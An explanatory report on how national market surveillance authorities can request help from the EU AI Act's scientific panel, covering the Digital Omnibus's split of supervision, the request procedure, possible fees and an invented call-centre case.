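# How EU member states can call on the AI Act's scientific panel

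## The scientific panel and the national authorities it can help

The scientific panel consists of up to 60 independent experts who support enforcement of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which sets common rules for AI across member states. The European Commission appointed the panel's first members in June 2026. They mainly advise the Commission, but Article 69 of the Act also lets member states call on them for help with national enforcement. The help a member state might want depends on which AI it supervises, and in July 2026 the EU's legislators changed which AI member states supervise.

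### The Act and its enforcers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates AI mainly by use. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk AI systems, the next level, are legal, but their providers (the companies or public bodies that develop them and put them on the market) must meet requirements on matters such as training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. These systems include software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and the AI safety component of a surgical robot. Some systems that pose less risk are subject only to transparency duties, and most AI in use is subject to few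 obligations or none. Separate obligations apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many different products.

For most AI systems, a market surveillance authority ("national authority" for short) checks compliance with the AI Act. The institution comes from product safety law. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the consolidated text of the Act's main provision on market surveillance, treats an AI system as a product under the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019. Each member state must appoint at least one such authority. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities investigate systems that pose risks or break the rules, take complaints from any person or company, demand corrections and impose penalties.

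The provider of a high-risk system must give these authorities full access to its documentation and to the data sets it used for training, validation and testing, if necessary through a remote technical connection. They can also obtain the source code if they both need it to assess whether the system conforms to the Act and have found that tests based on the provider's data and documents are exhausted or insufficient. These powers are useful to an authority only if it has people who can examine a training set or audit a model.

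Such people may be spread thinly across authorities, because Article 74 divides the work by sector. The body that already oversees a regulated product, such as a medical device, normally oversees the AI in it too. Financial supervisors oversee the high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services. For high-risk AI in law enforcement, border management and the courts, member states must choose their data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions of independence. One country can therefore have several national authorities, most of which work mainly on things other than AI. It must name one of them as the single point of contact.

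The AI Office is the part of the Commission that works on AI. It has no separate legal identity, since the Act treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. The Office supervises general-purpose AI models for the whole Union and decides on national requests for the panel's help.

### How the Digital Omnibus divides supervision

The original Act gave the Commission sole competence over general-purpose AI models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widened and clarified its competence over AI *systems*. Since 27 July 2026, the AI Office alone has supervised AI systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or corporate group developed both, such as a chatbot from the laboratory that trained its underlying model. The AI Office also has sole charge of AI systems that are, or are part of,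 an online platform or search engine formally designated as "very large" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Some systems stay with national authorities even though one company made both the model and the system. These are:

- AI systems related to products that the EU product legislation in the Act's Annex I covers
- AI systems in critical infrastructure
- certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide
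- AI systems for the administration of justice.

The legislators justify the exceptions in recital 31 of the Omnibus by saying that specific sectoral supervision exists in certain cases. The exception for police, border and financial bodies is awkwardly drafted. It is limited to systems that "fall under Article 74(6)", but that paragraph concerns only financial institutions, while police and border systems appear in Article 74(8). The limit is probably best read as applying only to the financial cases, though the wording doesn't settle this. None of the exceptions applies to AI in very large platforms, which remains under the AI Office's supervision whatever the field.

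National authorities supervise every AI system that does not use a general-purpose model, unless it is part of a very large platform. They also supervise systems that one company builds on another company's model, as many smaller software firms do. The AI Office's exclusive competence covers a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group, so national authorities supervise other deployers. For example, if an employer screens applicants with a tool from the company that trained the model, the AI Office supervises that company while a national authority supervises the employer.

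National authorities will keep encountering models that they do not supervise, and the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 75* provides for this. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. If a national authority suspects an infringement in an area that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. Both requests go to the AI Office as a regulator and are separate from a request for the panel's experts. The AI Office can also get help from a national authority by appointing its experts and investigators, if that authority agrees.

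### Which rules already apply

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council gave as reasons the late arrival of technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models |
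| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I |

The AI Office and the national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In December 2026 a national authority can therefore act on the nine prohibitions, the transparency rules and the literacy duty, which the Omnibus softened to a duty to "take measures". It can act only within its share of the division above. The AI Office, for example, handles cases where a model developer's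 own chatbot fails to tell users that it is a machine.

Applying even this short list can be technical, as the newest prohibition shows. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended to produce the forbidden material. But a general image generator is also illegal if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. To apply that test, an authority must find out how easily users get around the filters and compare the provider's measures with the state of the art. A small consumer protection agency might well want outside help with this work.

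The high-risk caseload will then build up slowly. A system that was on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new requirements unless its design changes significantly, although high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and AI safety requirements for machines will come through the EU's machinery regulation.

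### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the Act required the European Commission to set up the panel through an implementing act, a secondary law that fills in working details. The Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* ("the implementing regulation") in March 2025. It caps the panel at 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU member state and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the three European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries in the European Economic Area (EEA). The minimum of one applies only if suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats.

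Applications ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, almost nine months after applications closed, filling all 60 seats. Its published membership list includes at least one national of every EU member state. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three, the maximum. Iceland and Norway have one expert each and Liechtenstein has none. In total, 49 members come from EU and EEA-EFTA countries, one more than the minimum. The other 11 come from elsewhere and include the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter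 #115*, refers to both as holding those posts in November.

The experts serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. During their term they may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Act defines "provider" broadly, so the rule covers small software firms as well as frontier laboratories. It does not cover past employment, but each expert must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss an expert who breaks any of these rules. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, manages conflicts of interest day to day.

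The panel's expertise is mostly in general-purpose AI. The fields the European Commission names include capability evaluation, cyber offence, emergent systemic risks and the measurement of computing power. These suit the AI Office's work on frontier models better than a labour inspectorate's questions about a CV-sorting tool, although skill in testing models should carry over to some extent. The implementing regulation also allows for expertise in applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, but only "as appropriate".

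If the two-year terms run from 1 June 2026, the first panel will serve for only about six months after the Annex III requirements start, and its term will end before the requirements for regulated products apply. Unless the Commission renews many of the members, national authorities will do most of their work on high-risk AI systems with a different set of experts.

### Why member states have access

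The panel exists mainly for the AI Office, but recital 151 of the AI Act explains why member states can use it too. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, which guide interpretation but create no rights. The official text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 151* page, begins with the panel's support for enforcement, "in particular" the AI Office's monitoring of general-purpose models. Only the last sentence concerns the member states, which should be able to request support from the pool of experts to allow "the reinforcement of national capacities" that effective enforcement needs. The Commission repeated that purpose in recital 9 of the implementing regulation, where it named market surveillance authorities as the ones to call on the panel and added that their requests should be necessary and proportionate.

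It seems sensible for member states to share experts rather than each recruit their own, since all 27 have to enforce the same Act, whatever the size of their administrations, and some might need specialists only twice a year. But experts on loan can only strengthen an investigation that a national authority is already able to run. They can't open an investigation or order a product off the market, because those powers stay with the authority.

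Articles 68 and 69 of the Act provide for this help. Article 68 creates the panel, sets the conditions for membership and lists its tasks. Most of the tasks concern general-purpose AI, but the list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* also includes support for market surveillance authorities "at their request". Under the first paragraph of Article 69, in the amended text on ai-act-law.eu, member states can ask the panel's experts for help in enforcing the Act. The second paragraph allows for fees. The Digital Omnibus rewrote the fee rule, so older copies of the article are out of date on this point. The third paragraph requires the Commission to facilitate timely access to the experts and to coordinate their work with Union AI testing support, a separate source of technical help for national authorities.

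The implementing regulation keeps the distinction to some extent. Its list of the secretariat's duties has separate items for requests from market surveillance authorities to the panel and requests from member states for support from experts. But it sets out a detailed procedure only for the market surveillance authorities.

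## What national authorities can ask the experts to do

The AI Act does not define the "support" that member states can request, so its meaning has to come from the panel's task list in Article 68(3). The Digital Omnibus left that list unchanged. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, these tasks concern market surveillance:

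- supporting the work of market surveillance authorities, at their request
- supporting cross-border activities under Article 74(11), such as joint investigations by several countries' authorities, with or without the Commission
- supporting the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure under Article 81, in which the Commission reviews one country's measure against an AI system.

When the panel helps national authorities, it is formally working for the AI Office, because the Act lists all the panel's tasks under the words "shall advise and support the AI Office". This may explain why an authority has to go through the AI Office to reach the experts.

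### Advice without powers

Experts can advise an authority by examining documents, designing a test or explaining what a result means, but the authority makes the decisions and keeps its enforcement powers. Article 68(3) expressly preserves those powers in cross-border work.

If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must evaluate the system itself. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. The authority must defend that order itself, even if others helped with the analysis. It can choose the question it puts to the experts, but it can't dictate their analysis, because they may not take instructions from anyone.

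The Act doesn't explicitly say that an authority may show a company's files to the experts, but it seems to assume so. Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep information confidential, and panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality. The one clear obstacle arises when police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers of certain high-risk systems. The technical documentation must then stay on their premises, and only security-cleared staff of the market surveillance authority may see it. Panel members are not staff, so they probably can't help with those files.

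The panel could become involved in the same case twice under the safeguard procedure. If a company does not comply with an order, the authority must provisionally restrict the system and notify the other countries and the Commission. Other authorities then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If one of them objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission must decide whether the measure is justified within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the authority must withdraw the measure.

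The same panel members might therefore advise an authority on a test and later advise the AI Office on the resulting measure. The European Commission made conflicts of interest a factor in choosing experts for each task, but its implementing regulation doesn't specifically forbid using the same people at both stages. With 60 members to choose from, this overlap should be easy to avoid.

### How a request proceeds

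Under Article 14 of the implementing regulation, the authority sends the AI Office a request that states the purpose of the help, and it must show that the help is necessary and proportionate. The request must also relate to market surveillance under the AI Act, which seems to rule out, for example, asking the panel to help draft a national AI strategy.

The regulation does not define when a request is necessary or proportionate. But Article 15, which covers the panel's own requests for information from model developers, requires proof that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. A national authority could sensibly address the same points by explaining what its own staff have tried and keeping its question narrow.

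The AI Office then assesses the request. It must consider the panel's capacity and whether all member states will have effective access to the experts. A well-argued request might therefore fail because the panel is busy, or perhaps because the same country has already used the panel heavily. The regulation sets no quota for each country and reserves none of the experts' time for national work.

If the request passes, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors. In choosing them, it consults the panel's chair and considers expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security concerns. Panel members can express interest in a task, but the authority has no formal role in the selection. If the request fails, the AI Office must give the authority its reasons.

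The AI Office has two weeks from the day it receives a complete request to process it. At any time before deciding, it can ask for more information, and the request then counts as incomplete until the authority supplies it. In practice, then, two weeks is the minimum to plan for. That is too slow for some emergencies. Once the high-risk rules apply, an authority that receives a report of a serious incident will have seven days to take appropriate measures.

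Article 14 also leaves several things out:

- It sets no deadline for the experts' advice.
- It attaches no consequence to a late decision by the AI Office.
- It provides no appeal against a refusal. The authority can submit a better request, and its government might be able to sue in the EU courts, but the investigation would probably be over before a judgment.
- It does not require the AI Office to report on national requests, although the AI Office must regularly tell the AI Board, where the member states sit, about the panel's requests for information.

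The panel's rules of procedure could fill some of these gaps. The panel adopts them by simple majority, in agreement with its secretariat, and they must cover how it carries out its tasks and how it votes. Experts must finish their work within the timelines set in these rules. The rules might also settle whether the three appointed experts can answer an authority alone or need the whole panel's approval.

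The secretariat must publish the rules, but there is no sign yet that it has. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to the experts' declarations but mentions no rules of procedure. It also has no request form for national authorities and no advice to any of them, though the AI Office may deal with authorities privately. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person. It might have adopted rules then. The rules that Uuk reports from a meeting on 16 November belong to the Advisory Forum, a separate body that represents industry, civil society and other stakeholders.

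### Testing support and referrals

An authority that needs technical help could also turn to the Union AI testing support structures. Article 84, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 84 Union AI testing support structures* (2024), requires the Commission to designate one or more bodies to perform the same tasks for AI that the EU's product testing facilities perform for other goods, mainly testing at the request of authorities. These bodies must also give independent technical or scientific advice to any market surveillance authority that asks.

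The testing bodies' advisory role overlaps with the panel's, which is presumably why Article 69 requires the Commission to organise the two efficiently. The panel would naturally supply judgement, and the testing bodies equipment and staff. For instance, three experts could design an experiment that a testing body then runs. However, Article 84 sets no deadline for designating the testing bodies.

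In a referral, by contrast, the authority asks the AI Office to take on the case. This route is appropriate when the AI Office alone supervises the system. The official text on EUR-Lex requires the authority to go through its country's single point of contact, name the company, describe the facts and the provisions at issue, and give well-founded reasons for its suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the referral but doesn't have to act on it. If it acts, it must keep the single point of contact informed of major developments.

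The table compares these routes with the request for information about a model, which is available in high-risk cases.

| Route | When it fits | What the authority gets | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel support (Article 69) | It supervises the system but lacks expertise | Advice from a rapporteur and two contributors | Two weeks to process a full request; none for the advice |
| Union AI testing support (Article 84) | It needs tests or technical advice | Test results or advice | None in the article |
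| Information about a model (Article 75(3)) | It can't finish a high-risk investigation without the information | Whatever the AI Office considers relevant | 30 days |
| Referral (Article 75(2a)) | The AI Office supervises the system | A decision to act, or reasons for not acting | Four months |

### An invented example: the call-centre tool

Suppose a small software firm sells a tool that gives call-centre workers a live "engagement score". It built the tool on another company's general-purpose AI model, which can process audio. A worker complains to the national authority that her score drops whenever she sounds upset. The authority is responsible for the case because different companies made the model and the tool.

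The Act bans AI that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The firm replies that its tool only checks whether workers follow the script. The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. If the authority reads the ban in line with that definition, a score based on tone of voice could be illegal, while a score based only on a written transcript might not be. The authority therefore needs to know which signals the tool uses.

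The authority's staff obtain the firm's documents under their general market surveillance powers and compare some recorded calls with their scores. The upset workers scored lower, but they also used different words, so the staff can't tell whether voice or vocabulary lowered the scores. They ask the panel for a way to separate the two and for help interpreting the results. In the request, they describe their own attempt and explain why the firm's documents weren't enough to tell which was responsible. They leave out the legal question of whether the tool is banned.

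The AI Office receives the request on 1 March 2027, which would give it until 15 March. On 10 March it asks why a local university couldn't do the work, and the authority replies on 19 March. The request is complete only then, so the deadline moves to 2 April. The AI Office accepts, and the Commission appoints a rapporteur who specialises in testing models and two contributors, one of whom knows speech processing.

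The experts propose a controlled test. Actors read identical sentences in calm and distressed voices, at similar volume and speed, and the authority runs the recordings through the tool. In a second set of recordings, the words change while the tone stays the same. If the score falls when the same words are read in a distressed voice, the tool must be using something in the voice. It might be reacting to hesitation or poor audio rather than emotion, so the experts also look at what the firm trained the tool to predict. A training label such as "frustrated" would be strong evidence that the tool infers emotion.

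The experts report what they found and how sure they are. The authority must then decide whether such a score amounts to inferring an emotion. If the firm now argues that it monitors stress to protect workers' health, the authority must also decide whether the medical or safety exception applies. It can depart from the experts' advice, but it would need good technical reasons. If it finds a breach, it orders the firm to correct or withdraw the tool.

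Publishing the panel's advice before the investigation ends could show the firm how to adjust its tool to pass the test. The European Commission's implementing regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, and this appears to include advice to national authorities. It lists exceptions for confidential business information, trade secrets and the Union's strategic interests, but not for a continuing investigation. The authority could probably still ask the secretariat to wait, because Article 78 of the Act separately protects investigations.

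### If the firm sells the tool in three countries

Three authorities might now want to investigate together, with the panel's help. Article 74(11) allows authorities to propose joint investigations and requires the AI Office to provide coordination support, but it covers only certain categories of high-risk AI systems, and only if they pose a serious risk in at least two member states. The authorities in the example suspect a prohibited practice, which is a different legal category.

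In March 2027, Article 74(11) probably does not cover the tool. The Omnibus postponed both the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems, as recital 40 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms. Until 2 December 2027, it is hard to see how a workplace tool could belong to a category of high-risk systems.

After that date the answer is less clear. Annex III lists emotion recognition as high-risk only where the law permits it, so a banned tool would not be high-risk on that ground. But the annex also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and the call-centre tool might be one of these even if it turned out not to infer emotions. The authorities could then have a basis for a joint investigation while they were still finding out whether the tool was banned.

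In the meantime, each authority can ask for the panel's help with its own investigation, though the AI Office might well doubt that three requests about one tool are necessary. It would make more sense for one authority to ask and share the advice, subject to confidentiality. That authority must in any case tell the Commission and the other member states its results if it thinks the breach extends beyond its own territory. If the firm then ignores the authority's order and the authority restricts the tool, the other countries and the Commission have 30 days to object. If none of them does, the restriction counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too.

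For comparison, suppose a firm launches a hiring tool in the same three countries in early 2028, and applicants in all three complain that it ranks people with foreign names lower. Software that sorts job applications is plainly high-risk under Annex III, and this product is too new to be exempt as an older system. If the authorities find a serious risk in at least two of the countries, Article 74(11) allows them to propose a joint investigation with or without the Commission. Supporting that investigation is one of the panel's listed tasks.

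The authorities would also have a right to the firm's training and testing data, which would help the experts look for the source of the bias. If the documents did not show whether the tool discriminated illegally, an equality body could ask its national authority to organise a technical test, and the authority could seek the panel's advice on it. Article 14 does not specify who files the request in a joint investigation. Presumably one of the participating authorities would do so, and each would still make its own decision at the end.

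### Documents from the model's developer

In the call-centre case, the experts might want to know how the underlying model processes voices. The software firm may not know, and the authority does not supervise the model's developer. Under Articles 15 to 17 of the implementing regulation, the rapporteur can ask the Commission to demand documents or information from the developer of a general-purpose AI model if the panel needs them for one of its tasks, which include supporting national authorities.

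At least a third of the panel's members, currently 20 of 60, must authorise this. The rapporteur must show that the task can't be done otherwise and that the request is no broader than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to assess it, weighing the developer's trade secrets. A successful request allows the Commission to demand the documents but does not oblige it to. Persuading 20 experts to back a request about one call-centre product could be difficult, unless the model raised wider concerns.

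The authority would not see the documents by this route. Under Article 17, only the rapporteur and the contributors can have access, for a limited time. Before receiving anything, the rapporteur must promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and must describe how the experts will keep it safe. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. The experts could use the documents to form their advice but couldn't pass on the confidential contents.

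In a high-risk case, the authority could instead ask the AI Office for information about the model. That route doesn't clearly cover the call-centre tool in March 2027, for the same reason that Article 74(11) doesn't. Article 88(2) would still let the authority ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's developer, where this is necessary and proportionate to the authority's work, but the article doesn't guarantee that the Commission will act or share the results with the authority.

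An authority must give a firm the grounds for any order against it, and grounds that rest on documents the authority has never read would be hard to defend. In most national cases, a test that the authority can repeat on the product will probably be more useful than confidential documents about the model inside it.

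## What member states pay for the experts

A member state may have to pay for the panel's help, but the Commission has not published a price or explained when it would charge. Since 27 July 2026, any fee must match what the Commission pays the experts. The Commission pays many of its other outside experts €450 a day. At that rate, three experts working ten days each would cost €13,500.

### How the fee rule changed

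The original Article 69(2) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, allowed fees but left their structure and level, and the scale of any recoverable costs, to the implementing act that would set up the panel. In setting them, the Commission had to consider cost-effectiveness and the need to give every member state effective access to the experts. This might have let it charge smaller countries less.

The implementing act that the Commission adopted in March 2025 sets no fees for member states, so the Commission had no clear basis for billing them. The act's only provision on pay, Article 9, covers what the experts receive. The Commission pays them when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. Recital 7 bases this pay on the EU's Financial Regulation, which requires a fixed amount announced in advance for outside experts, but the act itself contains no figure.

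Eight months later, the Commission proposed removing its duty to set the fees in the draft Digital Omnibus, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It said this was "to simplify the procedure". Member states would instead pay the Commission's own rate. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the Omnibus because it considered the amendments technical.

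A bigger change in the proposal, set out in recital 13, would have let member states consult the experts "directly, without involvement of the Commission". At one stage the draft also deleted Article 69(3), which requires the Commission to facilitate access to the experts. With both changes, a national authority might have been able to hire a panel member much as it hires a consultant. The legislators adopted neither change and gave no reason in the final recital.

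Member states seem to have had little interest in the fee. On 12 February 2026, the Council presidency circulated its second compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2026), and 21 governments sent written comments. The collected comments, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Council of the European Union, 2026), include none on the fee rule or its recital, although the rule already had its final wording.

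Some of these governments were watching costs. Sweden wanted the Commission's rules on regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing new AI) to stay "within existing resources", and it warned that helping the AI Office could strain national authorities. Estonia, Latvia, Malta and Slovenia, which might be expected to worry about fees, commented only on other provisions. Governments may have discussed the fee in earlier rounds, but apparently they were not disputing it by February.

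The European Parliament didn't give a separate reason either. Its position of 16 June, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), replaced its March amendments with the text Parliament had agreed with the Council.

Under the new Article 69(2), member states still "may be required to pay fees", but now "at a rate equivalent to the remuneration fees applicable to the Commission". According to recital 30, the change is meant to simplify the fee structure, and the fees should equal what the Commission must pay "in similar circumstances". The Commission had appointed the panel only eight weeks before the new rule took effect, so probably no country paid a fee under the old rule.

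### What a request might cost

The new article refers to the implementing regulation for the rate, and the implementing regulation refers in turn to "the provisions in force at the Commission". The Commission didn't give a figure even when it was recruiting. Its European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) simply repeated Article 9. There is still no published rate for the panel, so the cost of a request can only be given as a formula:

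**number of experts × days each expert works × daily rate**

The best available guide to the daily rate is the EU Funding & Tenders Portal's *Contracts*, which explains the terms for outside experts, such as those who evaluate grant applications for the Commission. They receive €450 a day for work that includes travel, calculated to the nearest half day. The European Commission's *Expert contrat NEB Prizes 2025 Template* offered the same daily fee to the jury of a design prize.

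The panel's rate could be different. Evaluators who work remotely are paid what their individual contracts specify, and panel members would presumably do much of their work for national authorities remotely. The Commission has also adjusted fees to the complexity of the task for rapporteurs on its scientific committees on health and consumer safety.

Suppose that in the invented call-centre case from the previous section, the rapporteur and the two contributors each spend ten days reading the file, designing the voice test and interpreting the results. At €450 a day, their fees come to 3 × 10 × €450 = €13,500. The table also shows a shorter and a longer task, and what each would cost if the panel's rate turned out to be twice as high.

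| Days per expert | Total expert-days | Fees at €450 a day | Fees at €900 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | €2,700 | €5,400 |
| 10 | 30 | €13,500 | €27,000 |
| 30 | 90 | €40,500 | €81,000 |

Travel would add relatively little. The portal's allowances are €168 a night for accommodation and €113 a day for meals, local transport and insurance. If all three experts visited the authority for two days and two nights, their allowances would total €1,686, not including fares.

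The authority would have other expenses even if it paid no fee, such as the actors and recordings in the call-centre case. It might also need a translator, since the panel's working documents are generally in English, according to the call for experts. Translating a long file from Greek or Hungarian could cost a significant fraction of the experts' fees.

### Who would charge, and for what

Member states "may be required" to pay, but it is unclear who can require them to. Under the 2024 text, the Commission would have settled this in the implementing act, but the Omnibus removed its explicit power to set the fee structure there and didn't name anyone else to decide. The AI Office is the obvious candidate because it handles the requests. However, willingness to pay is not among the criteria in Article 14 of the implementing regulation, so the AI Office would have trouble justifying a refusal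 because an authority had declined to pay. The Commission could still clarify this by amending the implementing regulation.

It is also unclear who would receive the money. Recital 30 mentions fees that member states may have to pay "to the experts", which suggests direct payment. But that phrase comes from the Commission's proposal, which also let member states approach the experts directly. Now that requests go through the AI Office and the Commission appoints the experts, it would be simpler for the Commission to pay them and recover the money from the member state, whose authority would then receive one invoice instead of three.

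Paying experts through the Commission would also avoid a possible conflict with the limits on their contracts with AI providers. A public body that develops an AI system for its own use can be a provider, so if it paid an expert directly, someone would have to check whether the contract was allowed.

The Commission probably pays for the experts' travel. Under Article 9(2) of the implementing regulation, it reimburses travel "in connection with the activities of the scientific panel", whoever requested the task, and also subsistence where the secretariat considers this appropriate. The old Article 69(2) mentioned both fees and recoverable costs, but the new one mentions only fees, which also suggests that member states don't pay for travel. However, the Commission reimburses these expenses only within its available budget, so an authority that wants the experts to visit late in the year might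 be asked to contribute.

The hardest question is whether the Commission pays the experts at all when they work for a national authority. Article 9(1) covers tasks "requested by the AI Office pursuant to Article 68(3)". There are two plausible readings:

- **Narrow reading:** The national authority requested the task, so Article 9(1) doesn't apply. The experts then receive a fee only if the member state pays one.
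- **Broad reading:** The AI Office approves every national request, and the Act describes all the panel's tasks as support for the AI Office. The task therefore counts as one that the AI Office requested. The Commission pays the experts and may or may not pass on the cost.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, because Article 68(3) describes support for market surveillance authorities as given "at their request". It also fits recital 30, since "in similar circumstances" implies that the Commission's paid tasks are comparable to the national ones but not the same. But under this reading, three specialists could go unpaid if nobody decides to charge the member state.

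### Should member states have to pay?

One argument against fees is that they would deter the countries that most need help. A small administration is less likely to employ its own specialist in, say, speech processing, and it would pay as much for a ten-day task as Germany would. The Omnibus arguably made this worse by requiring the fee to equal the Commission's rate. That seems to rule out a reduced rate for small countries, although not charging them at all is still possible.

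The estimated cost only weakly supports this argument. A fee of €13,500 is probably less than a technical specialist's annual salary anywhere in the EU, so using the panel for an occasional difficult case would be cheaper than hiring someone. An authority that made ten such requests a year would pay €135,000 and might do better to hire a specialist. The small countries' silence in February 2026 also suggests that they weren't very worried, though they had no price to react to.

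Uncertainty about the cost could deter member states more than the cost itself. An official can't easily get spending approved without knowing the daily rate, the number of days or even whether there will be a bill. A small authority might decide not to ask for help rather than risk an unexpected bill of €40,500, which a large authority might be able to absorb.

The main argument for fees is that they would discourage unnecessary requests and so protect the experts' time. That time is scarce, because the panel works mainly on general-purpose AI and its members must also attend meetings and comment on documents. If each of the 27 member states made one ten-day request a year, the experts would spend 810 days on them, or an average of 13.5 days for each of the 60 members. The work would be spread unevenly, because only a few members would have the right skills for any given case.

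But a fee of this size probably wouldn't limit demand much. An authority with a weak reason for asking might still consider €13,500 good value for three leading specialists, while a poorer authority with a good reason might hold back. The AI Office can already address the problem more directly by refusing unnecessary requests and taking the panel's workload into account.

A better reason to charge member states is that the fees would pay the experts. If the narrow reading of Article 9 is right, panel members would be paid for working for the AI Office but not for helping a national authority, unless the member state paid them. Few might then volunteer for the unpaid tasks. Equal pay for both kinds of work would remove that problem.

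The EU budget could just as well cover the fees. At €450 a day, one ten-day request from every member state would cost the Commission €364,500 a year. If the Commission prefers to charge member states, it could at least tell authorities the maximum fee for each request before the work starts, as its contracts do for the outside experts it hires itself. A small authority could then get the spending approved before committing itself.

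## Whether national authorities are able to use the panel

To benefit from the panel, a national authority must exist in law, find out about a suspect AI system, turn its suspicion into a technical question, convince the AI Office that it needs help, and use the advice in a decision that would survive a court challenge. If an authority had an 80% chance of managing each step, and the steps were independent, it would manage all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The steps aren't independent, because a staff shortage would hurt an authority at several of them, so failures would probably cluster in the countries with the weakest administrations, which have the most to gain from shared experts.

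No national request for the panel's help has become public.

### Which authorities exist

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations. In March 2026, the European Commission's list of national single points of contact had entries for only eight of the 27 member states (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, for the European Parliament's research service). The Commission marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

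That list understates progress because it lags behind national law. For example, it had no entry for Finland or Hungary, although both had appointed authorities. In a fuller count on 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that nine member states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify some AI systems before sale. Twelve had done so only in part. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Of the five most populous member states, only Italy had named both.

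Countries differ widely in whom they have chosen and how far they have got, as some of the institute's entries show:

| Country | Who supervises, or is expected to | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Designated in 2025 |
| Spain | A specialised AI agency founded in 2023, with sector regulators | Agency designated; draft law pending |
| Poland | A new commission for AI | Lower house had passed the law; upper house had not yet voted |
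| Germany | The Federal Network Agency | Government bill not yet through parliament |
| Netherlands | Ten sector regulators | Draft law published in April |
| Belgium | Probably the telecoms regulator | No appointment |

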